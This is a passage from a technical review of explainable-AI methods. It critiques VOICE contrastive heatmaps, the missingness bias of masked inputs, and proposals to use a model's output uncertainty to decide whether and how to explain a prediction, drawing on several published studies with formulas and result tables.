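Grad-CAM has the lowest averages on both measures, but the measures often rank the explainers differently. For blur, Guided Backpropagation is the worst explainer by IoU and the best by SNR.

A more promising result comes from an adversarial image, which has small changes designed to cause a misclassification. VGG-16 classified the bull mastiff as a boxer, and the Grad-CAM heatmap still highlighted the dog's features, but the VOICE map moved to the cat's face. This is a single example, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib note that the overlap measure cannot capture the shift.

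### Does the pixel variance estimate the remainder?

VOICE justifies using contrasts by arguing that deleting the features $S_{P,Q}$, which separate $P$ from $Q$, would change the prediction. The reduced image is $S'_x=S_x-S_{P,Q}$, and its output is $y'=f(S'_x)$. VOICE never calculates $y'$ and instead takes the variance of the contrastive heatmaps. The deleted features also belong to $S_x$, the visible part, which the remainder holds fixed.

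Even a direct estimate of the variance would be biased if it focused on changes that alter the prediction. If 1% of the possible changes to the hidden area lower the output from 1 to 0, the variance is 0.0099. In a sample where half the changes do so, it is 0.25. A correct estimate would weight each change by how often it occurs, but VOICE gives every contrast class the same weight, whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.00002.

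The gradient of the loss shows what the pixel variance does measure. If $s_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability, the cross-entropy with $Q$ as the target has the gradient

$$\nabla J(P,Q)=\sum_c p_c\nabla s_c-\nabla s_Q .$$

The sum is the same for every $Q$, so it drops out of the variance across contrast classes. Grad-CAM's weights are averages of these gradients. Before the ReLU, the VOICE map for Grad-CAM is therefore the variance of the ordinary heatmaps for the $R$ classes, and the heatmap for $P$ counts the same as the others. The VOICE map shows where the network's evidence differs between classes.

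Unlike the remainder, this quantity does not depend on how images vary. If $x_2$ had the same value in every two-pixel image, the remainder with $x_1$ visible would fall from 0.01 to 0, but the network's gradients at a given image, and so its VOICE map, would not change.

Rescaling also removes the size of the variance, so the VOICE map, the IoU and the SNR describe where the contrasts differ but not by how much. None of the three would change if the variances in the four-pixel example were 100 times smaller.

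Independent tests of VOICE seem to be lacking, but in *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether heatmaps change with the class, which VOICE relies on. They compared the top 5% of pixels in the heatmaps for a network's two most probable classes. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt, they could not show that the median overlap was below half. They could on DenseNet-201, but not after switching to a different layer of the same network. A VOICE map may therefore depend on the layer the user picks. Where the class heatmaps are nearly identical, rescaling would magnify the small differences that remain.

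### Masked images outside the training data

VOICE does not run the network on masked images, so unnatural inputs do not distort its maps. Such inputs do affect the two terms of the split if they are calculated by masking. The split requires the average output over images with the same visible pixels. For the two-pixel image $(1,1)$ with $x_2$ hidden, that average is 0.7, but blacking out $x_2$ gives an output of 0.6.

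Hiding parts of the input can distort a real network's predictions much more. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once they had hidden a quarter of the image, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. Hiding the regions that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as hiding random ones, so the test could not distinguish a good explanation from a random one. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, largely avoided the problem because it can omit a patch instead of blacking it out.

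Scores from masking tests can also conflict with human judgement. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, built heatmaps from the change in output under random masks. Most of the maps were unreadable blotches, but on ResNet-101 they scored 0.844 when the test added pixels back in order of importance, compared with 0.687 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the test is unreliable. But the network may in fact depend on scattered regions that make no sense to people.

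Retraining the network on masked images, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recommends, makes such images familiar to it but produces a different model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) keeps the network unchanged and fits a linear correction to its outputs, so that a masked image gets the same prediction as the original. This reduces the drift towards particular classes and takes little computation. But the correction is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it, so its output is not $E(y\mid S_x)$ either. To estimate the remainder directly, one would fill the hidden area with many plausible alternatives that fit the visible part and measure the variance of the output. Sridhar and colleagues warn that such replacement methods are often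 complex and can introduce artefacts.

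## Output uncertainty as a guide to explanation uncertainty

Measuring explanation uncertainty directly means rerunning the explainer, retraining the model, or both. Estimating output uncertainty often takes much less computation, and a random forest provides an estimate with every prediction. Two recent proposals use output uncertainty to decide which predictions to explain and how. Both assume that explanations are less reliable where the prediction is more uncertain.

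### Choosing between an attribution, a counterfactual and no explanation

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule with three outcomes. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the user gets no explanation, only a warning that the model lacks training data for such inputs. If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, the user gets a counterfactual, the smallest input change that would alter the decision (for example, "your loan would be approved if your income were 10% higher"). If both are low, the user gets a feature attribution.

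One argument is that an explanation describes the model, which is a poor guide to the population where data are scarce. Where data are plentiful but the classes overlap, a small change in the input can change the prediction, so attributions are likely to be fragile. However, an example from the other class is always nearby, which favours a counterfactual explanation. Where the classes are well separated, attributions should be shorter and more stable.

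Zhu and colleagues estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in several ways. One applies the entropy split for ensembles, described in the introduction, to a random forest. Another uses the distance from the input to the centre of each class. Epistemic uncertainty is high if the input is far from every centre, and aleatoric uncertainty is high if several centres are about equally near.

A third method looks at the seven nearest training examples and uses Dempster-Shafer theory, as UbiQTree does, here with masses $m(A)$ on sets $A$ of classes. Mass on a set of several classes represents evidence that cannot tell them apart. The two uncertainties are

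$$\mathrm{EU}=\sum_A m(A)\log_2|A|,\qquad \mathrm{AU}=-\sum_A m(A)\log_2 P(A),$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability of $A$ after each set's mass has been divided equally among its classes.

Suppose a lender's data give one applicant a mass of 0.4 on "repays", 0.4 on "defaults" and 0.2 on the set of both. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.2 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.8. Another applicant resembles nobody in the data and has masses of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.9 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.1. The second applicant's aleatoric uncertainty is low only because there is little evidence for either outcome. Low aleatoric uncertainty therefore means that the classes are well separated only if epistemic uncertainty is also low.

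### Rank correlations on ten datasets

Zhu and colleagues tested the choice between attributions and counterfactuals on ten small tabular datasets. The model they explained predicts from the classes of the seven nearest training examples. They measured how sensitive its SHAP scores $\phi$ are to small changes in the input with

$$L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le 0.1}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

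They used the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual and measured its distance from the input. If their reasoning is right, inputs with higher aleatoric uncertainty should have more sensitive SHAP scores and nearer counterfactuals. The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with aleatoric uncertainty over the ten datasets, with the range in parentheses.

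| Method for aleatoric uncertainty | Counterfactual distance | SHAP sensitivity, all inputs | SHAP sensitivity, without the 30% of inputs highest in epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −0.69 (−0.89 to −0.45) | 0.21 (−0.31 to 0.68) | 0.43 (−0.05 to 0.68) |
| Class centres | −0.40 (−0.73 to −0.04) | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.38) | 0.24 (0.06 to 0.43) |
| Random forest | −0.18 (−0.69 to 0.30) | 0.32 (0.14 to 0.56) | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.44) |

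The strongest correlation, −0.69, follows largely from how the method works. The nearest-neighbour measure is high when the seven nearest examples have different labels, and in that case the counterfactual is one of those seven. The forest measure does not use these neighbours. Its correlations are much weaker and have the wrong sign on two datasets, Glass (0.15) and Ionosphere (0.30).

A nearby example may also fail to be a counterfactual, because Zhu and colleagues select it by its recorded label, not by the model's prediction. Suppose the approved applicant closest to Alice is surrounded by refused applicants. The model would refuse anyone with that applicant's details, so matching those details would not help Alice. This mismatch between label and prediction is most likely where the classes overlap, which is where the rule recommends counterfactuals. Sokol and Hüllermeier (2025), in *All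 You Need for Counterfactual Explainability*, consider a counterfactual ambiguous if it lies in such a region.

The SHAP correlations are modest. With the nearest-neighbour method, removing the inputs with high epistemic uncertainty raised the correlation on the Wine dataset from −0.31 to 0.52. This fits the lending example, in which an unfamiliar applicant has low aleatoric uncertainty because evidence is lacking. With the forest method, removing these inputs lowered the average correlation and reduced the correlation on breast cancer data from 0.36 to 0.07. For each of the three methods, the correlation after removal was not statistically significant on at least one dataset. With a fourth method, which applies only to two-class problems, there was almost no correlation on breast cancer (0.03) and Sonar (0.01).

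The reported p-values are also too small. For Ionosphere, Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.04 between class-centre uncertainty and counterfactual distance, with a p-value below one in a million. One test set has only about 106 inputs, so they must have pooled all 100 random splits of the same 351 rows and treated repeated rows as independent.

Part of the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and SHAP sensitivity may arise because SHAP is explaining probabilities. In logistic regression, the slope of the predicted probability $p$ with respect to feature $i$ is $p(1-p)\beta_i$. This is $0.25\beta_i$ at $p=0.5$ but only $0.0475\beta_i$ at $p=0.95$, so attributions change about five times as fast at the decision boundary as at $p=0.95$. If SHAP explains the log-odds of the same model instead, attributions change at the same rate everywhere and the correlation disappears.

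Zhu and colleagues use two examples to support withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, a decision that none of these correlations tests. In the Glass data, the most uncertain input was an outlier in barium content and refractive index, the two features that SHAP ranked highest. For a network trained on only 2,000 handwritten digits, the counterfactual for the most uncertain test image offered no useful insight.

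In the Glass example, SHAP may have been right that the unusual barium content drove the prediction. Scarce data are a good reason to distrust the prediction, but the attribution can still describe the model accurately. If a bank has refused someone because of such a prediction, withholding the explanation also hides a possible error.

### Deciding when a costly explanation is worth computing

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use epistemic uncertainty to decide how to allocate compute to explanations. Their program computes an explanation only if this uncertainty is below a threshold. When every prediction needs an explanation, they suggest a less compute-intensive method below the threshold and a more thorough one above it.

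Suppose estimating the uncertainty takes $m$ runs of the model, an explanation takes $d$ runs, and the program skips a fraction $\nu$ of the explanations. The cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q=\frac md+(1-\nu).$$

If LIME uses 5,000 perturbations and the uncertainty estimate uses 50 dropout samples, $m/d=0.01$. Skipping half the explanations then reduces compute to 0.51 of what explaining every input would take. Skipping half at random would reduce it to 0.50, so gating is worthwhile only if it skips the less reliable explanations.

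Mikriukov and colleagues tested this with five types of model on four tabular datasets. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability across trees, dropout samples or models trained on resampled data. For two types of boosted trees, they used the uncertainty of a separate random forest instead, which they acknowledge can be misleading where the two models' decision boundaries differ.

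In their main correlation test, they added increasing noise to up to 100 inputs. At each noise level, they recorded the average epistemic uncertainty and the average agreement (Kendall's τ) between the feature rankings for the clean and noisy inputs. Across noise levels, the correlation between these two averages was below −0.6 in most cases. In a similar test on photographs of tomato leaves, it was −1.0.

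These correlations are between averages, so they do not show that uncertainty identifies the individual explanations that are unstable. Suppose noise destabilises the explanations of half the inputs and raises the epistemic uncertainty of only the other half. The averages would still have a correlation of −1, but gating would skip the stable explanations and keep the unstable ones. Some of the tests also had very few noise levels. One adversarial attack had only three, and with three levels a correlation of −1 occurs by chance one time in six.

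A second, more convincing test compares individual inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues divided the test inputs into three equal groups by the forest's epistemic uncertainty, drew 50 from each and added small amounts of noise. On all three datasets, SHAP rankings changed most in the group with the highest uncertainty.

They then applied gating to 500 inputs at ten noise levels, counting an explanation as stable if its τ was at least 0.7. The table shows the results of skipping the more uncertain half. The first and last columns follow from their reported precision and recall.

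| Dataset | Stable explanations overall | Stable in the half explained | Stable in the half skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% | 55% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

Gating removed nearly all unstable explanations for beans and rice, but most of the explanations it skipped were stable. With a lower skipping rate, a smaller proportion of the skipped explanations can be stable. For rice, skipping only 10% left 94% of the remaining explanations stable, compared with 88% without gating, and about a third of the skipped explanations were stable. Mixing noise levels probably makes gating look better than it would at a single level, because more noise tends to both raise output uncertainty and destabilise explanations.

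Gating worked least well on wine quality, where the forest's uncertainty varied less across inputs. With LIME and a neural network on the same data, skipping the more uncertain half of the inputs slightly lowered the average τ, from 0.747 to 0.725, so gating did no better than skipping inputs at random would have.

Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that explanations with low epistemic uncertainty are more faithful to the model, because replacing the top-ranked features with typical values changed the log-odds more for these inputs. But this test depends on the size of the attribution scores as well as their accuracy. For example, if a linear model has exact scores of $(2,1)$ for one input and $(0.2,0.1)$ for another, replacing the top feature changes the log-odds by 2 for the first input and 0.2 for the second, although both explanations are perfectly faithful.

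They did not test switching to a more thorough method for uncertain inputs. Extra computation would reduce the explainer variance, but even an exact attribution would still change when the input changes.

### Why the two uncertainties can part

The covariance identity that Bley and colleagues proved shows how the two can part. Across randomly drawn models, with exact SHAP scores that sum to the prediction $f(x)$ minus the base value $b$, it reads

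$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)-b\big)=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\phi_j).$$

In the duplicated-income example, the scores are $(w,1-w)$ and $w$ has variance $s^2$, so the right-hand side is $s^2+s^2-2s^2=0$. If $w$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, then $s^2=0.09$ and two independently trained models rank the features in opposite orders half the time. Comparing the models' outputs would not reveal this disagreement, because every model makes the same prediction.

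Predictions can also vary while attributions stay the same. Suppose the models have the form $f(x)=a+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ and differ only in the intercept $a$. The prediction varies with $a$, but the base value shifts by the same amount, so no attribution changes. Some models might approve an applicant and others refuse, all with identical attributions. Gating on output uncertainty would skip this explanation although it is stable.

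The identity does guarantee something in one direction. For $d$ features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)-b\big)}{d}.$$

If the prediction varies relative to the base value, at least some scores must vary too, but possibly by very little. With 12 features and a standard deviation of 0.2 for $f(x)-b$, the average standard deviation of the scores can be as low as $0.2/12$, or about 0.017. There is no corresponding upper limit, because the scores can vary by any amount and still cancel. Output uncertainty can therefore be a reason for caution when it is high, but a low value does not show that the explanation is reliable.

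Bley and colleagues also describe two ways of reducing the covariance matrix to one number per feature. The diagonal entries are the variances of the scores, which show which attributions are uncertain. The row sums are the covariances between each score and the sum of all scores, which show which features make the output uncertain. In the duplicated-income example, the diagonal entries are $(s^2,s^2)$ and the row sums are $(0,0)$.

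### Disagreement between models and confidence in a prediction

In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) directly tested the link between output variance and attribution variance. They trained ensembles of boosted trees and neural networks on random subsets of three tabular datasets. They then separated the inputs on which the models disagreed unusually strongly from the rest and compared the two groups.

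On census income data, the scores from exact Shapley values, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP varied four to six times as much for the inputs with strong disagreement, and the variance of Integrated Gradients was 2.3 times as high. SmoothGrad's variance did not rise on the census data but nearly doubled on COMPAS, so the link between disagreement and variance depends on both the explainer and the data.

Other measures of quality changed little. On the census data, the entropy of the exact Shapley scores, which is higher when credit is spread over more features, rose only from 1.88 to 1.96. Shaikhina and colleagues also measured faithfulness as the correlation between the scores and the change in output when a feature is hidden. It was about zero for both groups, so it gives little support to their conclusion that explanations fail specifically on uncertain inputs. They recommend showing users the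 variance of the scores instead of withholding explanations.

They also distinguish disagreement between models from confidence, which they define as how far the average predicted probability is from an even split between the classes. Confidence is zero both when ten models all predict 0.5 and when five predict 0 and five predict 1, but disagreement is zero in the first case and as large as it can be in the second.

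The two measures are related, because probabilities with an average of $\bar p$ cannot have a variance above $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This limit is 0.0475 for an average of 0.95 and 0.25 for an average of 0.5. Deep trees often predict probabilities near 0 or 1, which puts the variance across trees close to the limit. A forest's epistemic uncertainty may then mostly reflect how close its prediction is to 0.5. This could affect the gating results, since those forests had trees up to 15 levels deep.

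Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP rankings can be unstable even for confident predictions, but this does not contradict the gating results. They kept one trained model and changed the background data, so they measured confidence and not epistemic uncertainty. The four studies compare different things:

| Study | Uncertainty in the output | Variation in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Aleatoric uncertainty | Change in SHAP scores when the input changes, and distance to a counterfactual |
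| Mikriukov and colleagues | Epistemic uncertainty | Change in rankings when the input changes |
| Shaikhina and colleagues | Disagreement between models | Variance of scores across the same models |
| Hwang and colleagues | Confidence of one model | Change in rankings when the background changes |

Only the comparison by Shaikhina and colleagues closely matches the variance identity. Their results suggest that the scores usually vary more where models disagree, so disagreement is a sensible way to choose which explanations to check first. But averages can hide cases where the scores cancel. The algebra suggests that these cases are most likely among strongly correlated features, for which none of the four studies reports separate results.

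### Aleatoric and epistemic labels for an explainer

Sokol and Hüllermeier revised their paper with Thies, and in that version they object to reporting aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately for a model and its explainer. Researchers often use "aleatoric" for an explanation's variation when the input changes, and "epistemic" for its variation across repeated or retrained models. For a prediction, however, aleatoric uncertainty means randomness in the outcome for given features, and changing the input does not measure that randomness. If the model outputs a class label without probabilities, it is also unclear how the explainer's two uncertainties should relate to the model's.

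They add that these definitions mix variation in the model with the explainer's randomness. They think the solution probably requires inherently interpretable models, such as simple linear models and decision trees, whose form is itself the explanation. Knowing a model's form also helps estimate its uncertainty. A linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from its decision boundary, even where it has no data, whereas a decision tree's confidence depends on the training examples in each region. An uncertainty estimate added from outside the model may miss this difference.

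Sokol and Hüllermeier acknowledge that reliable uncertainty estimates are hard and sometimes impossible to obtain, and that interpretable models lack dedicated methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that separate explainers remain largely unavoidable for existing systems whose internals are inaccessible. Their experiments used ensembles of 20 neural networks.

Running the explainer several times on each of several trained models splits the variance in the attributions into a model part and an explainer part, as described earlier, without requiring an interpretable model. Naming each part after its source, such as the training seed or the background rows, avoids having to classify it as aleatoric or epistemic. The method also works for a model that outputs only class labels, because SHAP can explain a label coded as 0 or 1.

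Another reply is that an interpretable model removes only the uncertainty that comes from the explainer. Anyone can read the coefficients of the model $wx_1+(1-w)x_2$ without a separate explainer, but if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of the same income variable, the data cannot determine $w$.
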